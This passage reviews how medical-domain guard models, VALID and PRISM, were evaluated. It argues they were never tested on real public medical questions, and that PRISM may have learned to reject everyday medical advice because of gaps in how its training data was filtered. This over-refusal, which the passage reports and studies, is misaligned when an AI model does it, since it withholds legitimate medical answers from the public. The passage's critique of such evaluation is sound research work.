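Zhang and colleagues filtered the medical conversations out of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two collections of real conversations, so that they could use the rest as off-topic examples. If they had also tested each guide on the medical conversations, they could have estimated how often it refuses answers to the public's medical questions.

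PRISM may have learned to reject some of these answers because a similar filter missed them in its training data. Zhang and colleagues used VALID's guide to filter medical text out of the Magpie dataset, but that guide recognises medicine mainly as it appears in PubMedQA. It was most likely to miss medical advice in everyday language, and any it missed became an example of what to reject. The researchers don't describe a medical filter for the ShareGPT conversations, so those may include more of this advice.

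Other researchers have noticed the lack of tests based on patients' questions. *MedHalu* (2024), a different work from *MedHallu*, found that existing tests of false medical answers were very different from the way the public asks chatbots for medical advice. Some used exam questions, for example, and another used summaries of health records. The researchers instead studied chatbots' answers to real healthcare questions from patients. An operator could run VALID or PRISM on answers to questions like these and have clinicians review every refusal.
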